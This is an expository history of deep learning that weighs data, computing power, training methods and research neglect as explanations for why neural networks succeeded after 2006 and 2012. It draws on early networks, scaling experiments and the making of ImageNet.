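# Why deep learning succeeded when earlier neural networks did not: data, computing power and the third wave of connectionism

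## Neural networks, their three waves and the rival explanations

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, which the program sets by working through examples. Deep learning means training such networks when they have many layers of units between input and output. It is now the dominant method in artificial intelligence, and language models, speech recognition, machine translation and image recognition all use it. Neural networks drew wide interest in the 1950s and again in the 1980s, but both times most researchers gave them up. A third attempt, after 2000, succeeded, and people who took part still disagree about why. Some credit larger datasets, some cheaper computing and some better training methods, while others blame the earlier failures on a research community that had stopped trying.

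### How a network computes and learns

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights, also called parameters, are adjustable. In their review *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare them to knobs, each of which changes the output a little. The units form layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each later layer works on the outputs of the one before, and the last gives the answer, such as a score for each kind of object. The layers in between are called hidden layers.

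The fixed function has to be non-linear, which means its graph is not a straight line. Otherwise a hundred layers could do no more than one, just as multiplying by 0.5 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying once by 1.5. The most popular choice in 2015 was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Earlier networks mostly used smooth S-shaped curves.

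One of the smallest networks with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden unit with a ReLU, and one output. In this example, the first weight is 0.5, the second is 3, and the input and the correct output are both 2. The hidden unit computes 2 × 0.5 = 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The output is then 1 × 3 = 3, which is too high by 1. A common measure of error is half the square of the difference, which here is 0.5.

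Backpropagation is the method for finding out which way to turn the knobs. It starts from the error and works backwards with the chain rule of calculus:

- The output is 1 too high, so a tiny rise in the output raises the error by 1 times that rise.
- The output is the second weight times the hidden unit's value, which is 1. The slope of the error for the second weight is therefore 1 × 1 = 1.
- A rise in the hidden value moves the output three times as far, because the second weight is 3, and a rise in the first weight moves the hidden value twice as far, because the input is 2. The slope for the first weight is 1 × 3 × 2 = 6.

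The two slopes together make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its slope. With a step size of one hundredth, the second weight goes from 3 to 2.99 and the first from 0.5 to 0.44. The output becomes 2.63, and the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.2.

In a large network, the saving comes from reusing the numbers worked out for one layer in the layer below it, so a single backward sweep gives the slopes for every weight. In practice most people use stochastic gradient descent, in which the program takes a few examples, averages their gradients, adjusts the weights, and repeats with the next few until the error stops falling. The method is called "stochastic" because each small batch gives only a noisy estimate of the true gradient.

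A low error on the training examples proves little about how a network will do on new ones. A network with enough weights can overfit, meaning that it stores the training examples one by one, including their quirks and wrong labels, and then does badly on anything new. Researchers guard against this by holding back a separate test set and reporting the network's error on it, called the test error.

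Most of the early networks in this history learned from labelled data, which are examples that someone has marked with the right answer. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that training takes, where each operation is one addition or multiplication. The toy network needs a handful per example. LeCun and colleagues mention systems with hundreds of millions of weights and as many labelled examples. At that size, one pass through the data takes at least tens of quadrillions of operations. The causes of deep learning's success are hard to separate partly because a bigger network tends to need more data to avoid overfitting, and training a bigger network on more data takes far more arithmetic.

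### The three waves

The best-known machine of the first wave was the Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s with money from the US military. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that its crude 400-pixel camera fed 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. Only one layer of weights could learn. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about how little such a machine can represent.

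The standard example of a function that a single threshold unit cannot compute is "exclusive or", where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so its threshold cannot be negative. Each weight must exceed the threshold so that either input alone turns the unit on, but the sum of the weights must not exceed it, or the unit would also turn on when both inputs are on. This is impossible, because two numbers that each exceed a non-negative threshold have a sum that exceeds it too. Adding a hidden layer solves the problem, provided there is a known way to train it.

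Haigh found that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. He attributes this partly to a rival school, led by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who held that brains and computers are both machines for processing symbols. Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) rejects the usual story about *Perceptrons* altogether. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, had published a way to train networks with several layers in 1965, four years before the book appeared, and a 1971 paper described a network with eight layers. These dates support Schmidhuber's view and suggest that American researchers dropped neural networks for reasons beyond the mathematics.

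The second wave came in the 1980s under the name connectionism, the approach that models thinking, or builds AI, with networks of simple units whose connection strengths are learned. Its central text was *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their collaborators. In 1986 Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made an existing method, backpropagation, famous with an article in *Nature*. According to Schmidhuber, Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970 and Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks in 1982. Rumelhart's group added a demonstration that hidden layers can learn useful features of the input that nobody programmed. Banks went on to use such networks to read cheques. But the error signal tended to fade as it passed back through many layers, and the networks failed on larger images. By the late 1990s, LeCun and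 colleagues write, the machine-learning field had "largely forsaken" them.

Some people date the third wave from 2006 and others from 2012. In 2006 Hinton and a few allies introduced layer-wise pretraining. They trained a network one layer at a time on unlabelled data, so that each layer learned to reconstruct the one below, and then trained the whole network with backpropagation. The 2006 date marks when this small group came to believe it could train deep networks again and popularised the term "deep learning". Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher, puts the third wave in the 2010s. Writing in Communications of the ACM, he gives most of the credit to the paper on AlexNet, the network with which Hinton and two students won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. That result won over researchers outside the group, including Malik, who recalls telling Hinton that the field would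 want results on its own real-world datasets.

If the third wave is dated from 2006, a new training method called pretraining looks like the cause, but by 2012 the most conspicuous novelties were a huge labelled dataset and training on graphics chips. Pretraining now seems much less important. In 2010 Dan Ciresan and others in Schmidhuber's group trained deep networks with plain backpropagation and no pretraining, and set a record on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. LeCun and colleagues, who had championed pretraining, now say that it turned out to matter only for small datasets. Schmidhuber also disputes the 2012 date, objecting in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that his group's networks were already winning image contests in 2011.

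### If the method was old, what changed?

Malik notes that the main design features of deep networks are still those of the 1980s. *Neurons Spike Back*, a sociological history by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), quotes an anonymous researcher's memory of the 2012 announcement. Fei-Fei Li, who had led the making of ImageNet, asked Yann LeCun whether the winning models really differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun supposedly answered that they were "exactly the same". The anecdote was told for effect more than five years later and is a bit too neat, since AlexNet, the 2012 network, used ReLUs and some other techniques that LeCun's early networks did not. The big difference was size. Timothy B. Lee reports in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that LeCun's 1998 document reader had 60,000 parameters and AlexNet had 60 million,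 a thousandfold increase that had become both possible and worthwhile.

In slides from January 2015, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton asks what was actually wrong with backpropagation in 1986 and replies that everyone, himself included, had drawn the wrong conclusions. He lists four problems: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, "We initialized the weights in a stupid way", and "We used the wrong type of non-linearity."

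Hinton's factors are best read as rough orders of magnitude. LeCun's postal dataset of the late 1980s held 9,298 handwritten digits, and the 2012 contest supplied 1.2 million training images, about 130 times as many. Schmidhuber's rule of thumb is that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, which gives a factor of about 160,000 from 1986 to 2012. Both ratios are well below Hinton's. They are crude, because a photograph holds far more information than a scanned digit and budgets grew too, but they suggest that nobody should rely on his exact figures.

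Bad initial weights can stall a network that has all the data it needs. If the first weight in the toy network starts at −0.5 instead of 0.5, the hidden sum is −1, the ReLU turns it into zero, and both slopes are zero, so training on that example changes nothing. The delay in adopting a better non-linearity is stranger. Schmidhuber points out that Kunihiko Fukushima had introduced ReLUs in 1969, so the better function was available for some forty years. Either few people thought to try it in deep networks, or they lacked the computers to discover that it helped.

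Hinton's view of the remedy has also changed. In *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, a talk abstract from his pretraining period, he likewise blamed scarce labels and weights that were hard to optimise, but he held that pretraining on unlabelled data could overcome both.

Li stresses the role of data. ImageNet holds 14 million labelled pictures in nearly 22,000 categories, while her earlier dataset, Caltech 101, had 9,000. In a 2024 interview quoted by Lee, she said that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". The main objection is that ImageNet's data brought only slight improvements without neural networks. The winners of her own contest in 2010 and 2011 used the same data with support vector machines, a kind of kernel method, which classifies a new case by its similarity to stored examples. Li does not claim that data were enough on their own, and describes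 2012 as the moment when neural networks, big data and graphics chips came together.

Schmidhuber argues for the hardware explanation in a section of his history titled "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" His strongest evidence is the MNIST record of 2010. The benchmark dated from the 1990s and the training method was even older, so the graphics chips were the obvious new ingredient. A founder of Thinking Machines, which built massively parallel computers in the 1980s, offers some independent support. In a memoir recorded for Web of Stories, he recalls that people did try neural networks on the company's machine, but it was still "thousands of times too slow". But Malik says that computer-vision researchers regarded MNIST as a toy, and that a record on it did not convert them. Cheaper computing also helped every other method, so hardware alone does not explain why neural networks gained the most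 from it.

The remaining explanation is that the research community neglected neural networks. Cardon and colleagues describe 1995 to 2007 as a time of rejected papers and very little institutional support, with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research as the only steady backer. Malik remembers a joke that the words "neural networks" in a title predicted rejection at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Part of the reason was technical. The error of a support vector machine forms a single valley, so a program is sure to reach the bottom, whereas the error of a neural network has many valleys and gradient descent might stop in a poor one. LeCun and colleagues report that this is rarely a problem in practice with large networks. If so, the field turned away partly because of a mostly groundless fear.

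But the neglect may have been more a result of the failure than a cause of it. One researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues says that outside about five laboratories "nobody could get those machines to work". Their citation counts also don't fit a simple story of exile, because connectionist publications became dominant again relative to work on symbolic AI from the mid-1990s, just as the bad years began. Neural networks seem to have lost their standing in machine learning and computer vision while many people elsewhere kept using them.

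Most of the people offering these explanations have a stake in the answer, as Schmidhuber openly says of himself. Their explanations also overlap. If a large network needs both a large dataset and a fast computer, removing either one ruins the result, so advocates of data and advocates of computing power can each claim all the credit for their own factor.

Other evidence can be more reliable than memory. Dates help a little, since an ingredient already in place in 1990 cannot by itself explain why networks succeeded in 2012. Contests compare methods on the same data in the same year, though the winner usually differs from the losers in several ways. A more informative test is to rerun a network from the 1980s or 1990s, changing only the data, only the computer or only the training method. Experiments that vary data, parameters or training compute over a wide range show how much error falls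 with each tenfold increase, but only within the range tested.

Statisticians can divide past progress into shares for data, computing and methods, but the shares will depend on how they assume the causes combine. Theorists can try to explain why neural networks should gain more from extra data than kernel methods do. Researchers can also test the data explanation on tasks where data are still scarce. If deep learning won because of large datasets, its lead should shrink or vanish on those tasks.

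## What the networks of the 1980s and 1990s had, and where they fell short

Neural networks of the late 1980s could pronounce English and read handwriting, and in the 1990s banks paid for them. The networks' developers published the number of weights, the number of training examples and often the days of computer time, so the size of these networks and the resources used to train them are on record.

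### Networks that worked

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network called NETtalk to turn English spelling into speech sounds. The task is difficult because English spelling is irregular. The "a" in "have", for example, sounds different from the "a" in "gave". NETtalk took in seven letters at a time and gave the sound of the middle one. It had a single hidden layer of 80 units and 18,629 weights, and its training text was a transcript of 1,024 words spoken by a child in first grade. After 50 passes through the transcript, it got 95% of the sounds right, but it got only 78% right on the child's next 439 words, which were not in its training text.

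A gap that wide suggests overfitting, and training on more words did help. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained a network with 120 hidden units on the 1,000 most common English words, then tested it on a dictionary of 20,012 words. It got 77% of the sounds right. One training pass through the dictionary raised the figure to 85% and five passes raised it to 90%, though by then they were testing it on words it had trained on. A window of eleven letters also worked better than one of seven. They had chosen seven partly because "we were limited by our computational resources". Their simulator ran on a VAX minicomputer and processed about two letters a second with a network of 10,000 weights. At that speed, the 120-unit network would have needed about two days for one pass through the dictionary.

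*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network trained at Bell Labs on 7,291 handwritten digits from American envelopes, each shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The network had three hidden layers and 9,760 parameters. Training took 23 passes through the data and three days on a Sun workstation. Afterward, the network misread 0.14% of the training digits but 5.0% of 2,007 new ones.

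The low number of parameters was deliberate. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues explain in a follow-up paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, that a network with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer would have far too many parameters to do well on new digits. They built in some knowledge of images instead. A stroke that helps to identify a digit in one corner of the image probably helps in another, so they slid each small detector across the whole image. Each detector looks at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, which takes 25 weights and a threshold, and it has 576 positions. Using the same weights and threshold at every position reduces the number of parameters from 576 × 26 = 14,976 to 26. Networks of this kind are called convolutional, and AlexNet was one.

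Le Cun and colleagues made the follow-up network even smaller by deleting the weights that mattered least, which left 2,578. They also added some printed digits to the data. The test error was 3.4%, but all the mistakes were on handwritten digits, so the error on those was about 4.6%, only slightly better than before. They attributed about half the mistakes to digits that an earlier program had cut out badly and another quarter to test digits with the wrong label, and a bigger network could have done little about either problem.

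A post office can use a machine that rejects some digits, provided it rarely misreads the rest. When the network rejected the most doubtful 9% of handwritten digits, its error rate on the rest fell to 1%. This figure is slightly optimistic because Le Cun and colleagues chose the cut-off using the test digits. The whole system read ten to twelve digits a second on a personal computer with a signal-processing chip.

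The work led to a cheque reader that the company NCR sold to banks. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes LeNet-5, the convolutional network inside it. The paper gives the reader's workload as several million cheques a day in one passage and millions a month in another, but either figure is serious industrial use. LeCun and colleagues also compared LeNet-5 with rival methods on MNIST, which has 60,000 training digits in images 28 pixels wide. Convolutional networks outperformed everything else they tried, though they were judging their own invention. They also report that a large proportion of commercial text-reading systems already used networks trained with backpropagation, which suggests there was real demand for the method.

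"Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" (1998) credits progress in pattern recognition to cheap machines with fast arithmetic, large databases, and learning methods powerful enough to use both. People later gave almost the same explanation for the breakthrough of 2012. In 1998, however, this combination produced a good cheque reader, while most of machine learning carried on without neural networks. If the same factors explain the 2012 breakthrough, it can only be because the amounts of data and computing power had grown.

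### What researchers knew about scale

Most neural network researchers of the period believed that a network with too many weights for its data would fail, and they had experiments to support this. In *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, a 1989 conference paper, Morgan and Bourlard cite "Uncle Bernie's Rule", the engineer Bernard Widrow's rule of thumb that a network needs ten training examples per weight. They trained networks of different sizes to recognise the sounds of German speech from 26,767 short samples. A network with 20 hidden units, which had slightly fewer weights than samples, classified 62.7% of new samples correctly. With 200 hidden units, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 86.7% on the training samples but fell to 59.6% on new ones.

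So ten times as many weights lowered performance by only three percentage points. Morgan and Bourlard put this down to stopping the training as soon as results on held-out data got worse, and they suggested that the usual guidelines had been too cautious. In one of their tests on artificial data, the best network had five times as many weights as there were numbers in the training set. Even so, they concluded that networks with many more parameters than measurements "will certainly reach lower levels of peak performance" than simpler ones. AlexNet later had about 50 parameters for every training image. Morgan and Bourlard could hardly have tried anything like it, since all their artificial tests together took roughly a trillion operations, less than a ten-thousandth of what the large systems of 2015 needed for one pass through their data.

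At Bell Labs the question was practical. Training a network on the full set of digits took weeks, and the laboratory wanted to know beforehand whether it would be worth the wait. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, a paper of 1993, found that they could predict the answer from smaller runs. They assumed that the error on new examples falls towards a floor as the training set grows, while the error on the training examples rises towards the same floor:

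test error = a + b / l^α

training error = a − b / l^α

Here l is the number of training examples, a is the floor, and b and α are numbers to be measured. Adding the two errors gives 2a. Subtracting them gives 2b / l^α, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales and so is easy to extend.

Suppose a network trained on 10,000 digits misclassifies 5% of the test digits and 1% of the training digits. The floor is then 3%, halfway between the two, and more data can't bring this network's test error below it. The gap between test and training error is 4 points. If α is one half, four times as many digits will halve the gap to 2 points, so at 40,000 digits the test error should be 4%.

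Cortes and colleagues tried the method on an enlarged version of LeNet. From three smaller training runs, they predicted that with all 60,000 digits its error would be less than half that of the old network. They went ahead with the three weeks of training, and the result was close to the prediction. The method was effectively a scaling law, and they used it as such laws are used today, to decide whether to do a large training run. They also found that on harder tasks the error floor tended to be higher and α smaller, so extra data helped most slowly where networks performed worst.

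An error floor may come from the network or from the data, and the two need different remedies. In *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality* (1994), Cortes, Jackel and Chiang separated them by making the network larger until the floor stopped falling. They used 14,512 training examples, drawn from three weeks of error logs, to predict faults on AT&T's long-distance lines. Always guessing "no trouble" would be wrong 33% of the time, and the best network, with just 5 hidden units, was wrong 29% of the time. Larger networks overfitted. The estimated floor settled at about 24%, and a very different learning method gave 25%. They concluded that the logs did not contain enough information, because AT&T had not collected them for this purpose. More of the same data would have reduced the error by four or five percentage points at most.

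By 1998 LeCun and colleagues had a formula that accounted for the size of the network as well as the number of training examples. They write that the gap between test and training error is roughly k(h/P)^α, where P is the number of examples, h is the network's capacity to fit arbitrary data, k is a constant, and α is between 0.5 and 1. A network with twice the capacity therefore needs twice as many examples to keep the gap the same, so it would make sense to increase both together.

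Dan Ellis and Nelson Morgan, at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, trained networks of different sizes on recordings of American news broadcasts. Each network had one hidden layer, took in nine successive slices of sound and scored 54 possible speech sounds. Another program assembled the scores into words. They tried hidden layers of 500 to 4,000 units on 9 to 74 hours of speech, and then went beyond those ranges. *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort* (Ellis, 1998) gives the word error rate for three sizes, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words actually spoken.

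| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Training time | Word error rate | Combined with a second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% | 26.8% |

Ellis also switched to a newer set of labels for the run in the last row, so some of the final improvement may come from that change.

In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan (1999) found that more data and more parameters both helped, but for the largest systems each doubling brought less improvement than the one before. For a fixed amount of training time, the best results came at about 25 training patterns per parameter. Training time depends on the product of the two numbers, so a fixed amount of it forces a choice between a bigger network and more speech. One of their 4,000-unit networks had 684,000 weights. Cut into steps of 16 milliseconds, 74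 hours of speech make 16.6 million patterns, or 24 for every weight.

Computing time made it hard to go further. Doubling both the network and the data roughly quadruples the arithmetic, so the next step would have taken two to three months of computing in a six-month project. Each doubling in the table cut the error by about a tenth. Had that continued, halving the error would have taken about seven more doublings, requiring 18,000 hours of transcribed speech and 16,000 times the arithmetic. By Schmidhuber's rule of thumb, computing takes about twenty years to become that much cheaper. This estimate is crude and probably optimistic, since returns were already diminishing. But it suggests that a well-informed researcher in 1999 could believe that scaling up would work and still see no way to scale up far enough.

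### Why the error signal faded

All these networks were shallow. NETtalk and the Berkeley speech networks had one hidden layer, and the 1989 zip-code network had three. Anyone who wanted many more layers ran into the fading error signal. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's in Munich, analysed this problem in a German-language diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (1991). He was studying networks that process sequences, but the arithmetic is easier to follow in a plain stack of layers.

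Most networks of the time used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a unit's output is s, the slope of the curve is s × (1 − s). The slope is at most 0.25, when the output is 0.5. It falls to 0.09 at an output of 0.9 and to about 0.01 at 0.99.

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal at every layer by a weight and by the slope of the unit's sigmoid function. Take a chain of ten units in which every weight is 1 and every slope has its largest possible value, 0.25. The signal falls to about 6% of its original strength after two layers, about a thousandth after five, and about a millionth after ten. The weights near the input then change about a million times more slowly than those near the output, so the early layers stay close to their random starting values while the last layers train on their output.

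Larger weights do not easily fix this. A weight of 4 would exactly cancel a slope of 0.25, but large weights also push units towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is much smaller. If the weight times the slope is more than 1, the signal explodes. For example, a factor of 2 per layer becomes 1,024 after ten layers. A real layer adds up many such chains, some positive and some negative, so the shrinkage is less regular than in this example. The signal still tends to shrink or grow by some factor at each layer, and that factor has to stay very close to 1 to keep the signal from vanishing or exploding over many layers.

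The problem is worst in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their hidden values back in at each step. For training purposes, a recurrent network that has read 100 words is a network 100 layers deep. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that training gets harder as the gap grows between a piece of information and the moment when it is needed. A follow-up from 1995, *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, has the formula. If x_t is the network's hidden state at step t, the effect of an early state x_τ on a later one is a product with one term for every step in between:

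∂x_t/∂x_τ = (∂x_t/∂x_{t−1}) × (∂x_{t−1}/∂x_{t−2}) × … × (∂x_{τ+1}/∂x_τ)

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi also identified a trade-off that no choice of weights in such a network removes. To store information reliably for a long time, the network has to resist small disturbances, which means that a small change in its state must die away over the following steps. But the gradient measures how much a small early change matters later, so it vanishes in a network that stores information reliably.

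It's less clear how much of the failure vanishing gradients explain. The networks in LeCun's group used an S-curve running from −1 to 1, whose slope can be as high as 1, so the error signal shrank less at each layer. Three layers of ordinary sigmoids can shrink it by a factor of 64, which makes training harder, but the zip-code network trained well enough to fit nearly all of its training digits and had more trouble with new ones. By 1997 recurrent networks also had a remedy, long short-term memory (LSTM), in which special units carry the error signal back at constant strength. LSTM could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps, yet recurrent networks did not take over speech recognition or translation in the years that followed. Vanishing gradients are a good explanation for why so few people built deep networks in the 1990s, but they explain little about why shallow networks did not perform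 better.

### Support vector machines and the quarrel over convexity

The support vector machine, which displaced neural networks in machine learning, came partly from the same laboratory. Bernhard Boser, who had worked on the zip-code network, was listed first on the 1992 paper that introduced the method in its modern form. Vladimir Vapnik, another of its inventors, was one of the five people who worked on the Bell Labs learning curves. A support vector machine separates examples of two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin to the nearest examples on either side. The user does not have to design layers or choose random starting weights. The method gave very good results for little effort on a few thousand examples, which was as many as most researchers had. The heavy computation it required on large datasets did not yet matter to them.

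The support vector machine's single-valley error surface is called "convex", and according to Cardon and colleagues, the lack of this property became the standard objection to neural networks. A pioneer of deep learning in France told them that for years, submitted papers came back with the reply "they're not convex!" LeCun called this attitude "convexitis". In 2007, after the NIPS conference turned the group down, its members held their own meeting at a hotel in Vancouver, where LeCun gave a talk entitled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?"

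LeCun argued that researchers had chosen their machines to suit the theory. A convex method finds the best answer its design allows, but if that design is too simple, a merely good answer from a richer one may be better. There was some evidence for this as early as 1998, when LeCun and colleagues noted that poor valleys seemed to do little harm. They called this "somewhat of a theoretical mystery" and guessed that a network larger than its task requires has extra directions in which to escape them. The sceptics still had reason to doubt, because nobody could prove that the next network would behave as well as the last. Malik recalls in Communications of the ACM that the same worry about poor valleys came up at the 2012 workshop where researchers heard the AlexNet results. It faded only after other groups had repeated the success on their own problems.

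These memories may be unreliable. Cardon and colleagues base this part of their history on three interviews with French researchers, all of whom took part in the revival. The two interviews they quote on the years when neural networks were out of favor date from 2018, long after the networks had succeeded. The pioneer was involved in the dispute, and a person whose papers were rejected is not the best judge of why. Rejected papers also leave little public record, so it is hard to tell a prejudiced review from a fair one.

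The other witness, a computer-vision researcher, is more useful because his story reflects badly on him. He says that when LeCun was a visiting professor at his laboratory, nobody wanted to have lunch with LeCun. LeCun would say that his ten-layer network did as well as the fashionable methods. His hosts would ask what was new about that, since it worked no better than the last one, and LeCun would answer that there wasn't enough data. If this is accurate, at least one laboratory could train ten layers when most people thought it hopeless, but gained little from it on the datasets of the day. One man's recollection is weak evidence, but Malik gives a similar reason for the lack of interest. He writes that the remaining believers put much of their effort into learning without labels, which brought little success on the benchmarks that the field cared about.

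The snubs were probably real, but they were far from universal. LeCun's long paper of 1998 appeared by invitation in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, a leading engineering journal. The 1998 broadcast-news evaluation publicly measured the performance of speech recognisers, so its evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Ellis lists the error rates of nine groups. The neural-network system, SPRACH, came seventh in both parts of the main test, with 21.7% and 20.0% of words wrong, compared with 14.5% and 12.4% for IBM's system. Other groups had put a lot of work into adapting their systems to individual speakers, so the gap is not a clean comparison between networks and their rivals. Still, SPRACH's error rates were reason enough to choose another speech recogniser that year, even for someone with no prejudice against neural networks.

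## Where the data came from: the web, paid labelling and mobile phones

In 1999 the Berkeley speech group would have needed about 18,000 hours of transcribed speech to halve its error rate. Within a decade Google had thousands of hours from a single telephone service. Photographs and text accumulated over the same years, mostly because people had put them on the web for their own reasons. To make training data, researchers paid people to label photographs and transcribe speech, while text turned out to need no labels.

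### How ImageNet was made

ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a Princeton database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a tree. Huskies come under working dogs, working dogs under dogs, and dogs eventually under mammals. WordNet has around 80,000 sets of nouns, and in *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 photographs each, about 50 million in all. Flickr alone held more than 3 billion photographs, but nobody had sorted them.

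The first plan was to hire undergraduates to label the pictures. Fei-Fei Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, calculate how long this would have taken. There were 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate pictures in each, and three people had to check every picture. At two pictures a second, the work would have taken 600 million seconds, or 19 years for one person working day and night. They also considered having software do part of the sorting, but a dataset labelled by a program can only be as good as the best programs of its time, and they wanted one that would help programs improve.

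Amazon had recently launched Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 of its workers in 167 countries worked on ImageNet.

The team began each category by searching for its synonyms on several image search engines, which its poster, ImageNet (2009), lists as Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team created more queries. It added words from the parent category, turning "whippet" into "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, it had over 10,000 candidates per category on average. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so 10,000 candidates would yield about 1,000 good pictures, the top of the range the team wanted.

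Workers then saw a set of candidate pictures with a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia. They marked every picture that contained the object, even if it was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. Each picture needed more than one vote, because workers make mistakes and some ignore the instructions. The number of votes needed also varied by category. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, but six workers who looked at one possible Burmese cat split three to three.

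So the team first measured the difficulty of each category. At least ten workers voted on every picture in a random sample, and the team used their votes to work out how reliable each combination of yes and no votes was. Two yes votes made a picture 97% likely to show a cat, but only 83% likely to show a Burmese cat. A third yes vote raised the figure for a Burmese cat to 90%. Workers then voted on the remaining pictures until each one reached a set level of confidence. At a 95% level, two yes votes would be enough for a cat, but a Burmese cat would need at least four.

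By 2009 this process had produced 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories. A separate group of people checked a random sample of 80 categories and judged 99.7% of the pictures in them to be correctly labelled. About a fifth of the categories had very few pictures. Some subjects, such as the vespertilian bat, were rare on the web, and others, such as two-year-old horses, were hard to identify from a photograph.

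Understanding AI, drawing on Li's memoir, reports that three people looked at each of the 14 million pictures in the final collection. The 2009 paper describes a varying number of votes, so three is probably an average. If the same average applied to the rejected candidates, 22,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each would have taken about 660 million judgements.

The labelling work contributed more to ImageNet's accuracy than to its size. A rival collection called TinyImage already had 80 million pictures, which its makers had gathered automatically by sending WordNet's words to search engines. But each picture was only 32 pixels wide, and between 10% and 25% of them were clean examples of their category. Deng and colleagues tested the effects of accuracy and resolution without using neural networks. They used a very simple recogniser that finds the 100 stored pictures most similar to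 a new one and classifies it by their labels. It did better with ImageNet's checked pictures than with the unchecked candidates, and a related method that used full-size pictures did much better still.

Most researchers never used most of ImageNet's 15 million pictures. Li and Deng observed in 2017 that most work still used only the million or so pictures from the contest to pretrain networks. Relatively few people had used the category tree either, so WordNet seems to have mattered mainly as a list of things to collect pictures of.

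### Simple methods benefited first

Language researchers had large datasets well before ImageNet, but they mostly used them with programs much simpler than a deep network. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. They could have designed a better algorithm or given the program more sophisticated information about each sentence. Either would have taken a lot of work, so they first tested what would happen if they trained existing methods on far more text.

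Banko and Brill's task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". The program hides the word and predicts from its neighbours which one belongs there. Well-edited text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. They tested on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* that they had kept out of the training text.

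They compared four learners. One was a perceptron, the kind of one-layer network Rosenblatt had built in the 1950s, so the group was not strictly non-neural, but nothing in it had a hidden layer. All four were still improving at a billion words, and each tenfold increase in text brought a roughly equal gain in accuracy. One learner, naive Bayes, which combines the evidence of the surrounding words as if each were independent, shows the size of the effect:

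| Words to tell apart | Error with 1 million words | Error with 1 billion words |
|---|---|---|
| then, than | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| among, between | 18.2% | 9.8% |

Combining several learners by vote improved accuracy when the training text was very small, but it helped little beyond a million words and reduced accuracy on the largest sets. Banko and Brill concluded that researchers should put more effort into collecting text and less into comparing algorithms on small samples.

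Few tasks come with free labels, so Banko and Brill also tried having the program make its own. They trained ten classifiers on a million words, used them to label the rest of the text, and kept only the cases where all ten agreed. This helped only up to a point. In choosing between "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.2% as the program added about 100 million words labelled this way, then fell to 95.9% at 500 million. With correct labels throughout, accuracy reached 98.8%.

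A machine translation program needs a language model, which scores how natural a sentence sounds in the target language. The standard kind counted n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) spread this counting over many machines at Google. They used up to 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text and found as many as 300 billion different n-grams.

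Even so much text will not contain every reasonable phrase, and a model that gave unseen phrases a score of zero would be useless. Brants and colleagues used a crude remedy that they called Stupid Backoff. If the text contains the full phrase, the score of word w after words a, b and c is its share of the cases:

S(w | a b c) = count(a b c w) / count(a b c)

If it does not, the program drops the earliest word and applies a penalty, usually 0.4:

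S(w | a b c) = 0.4 × S(w | b c)

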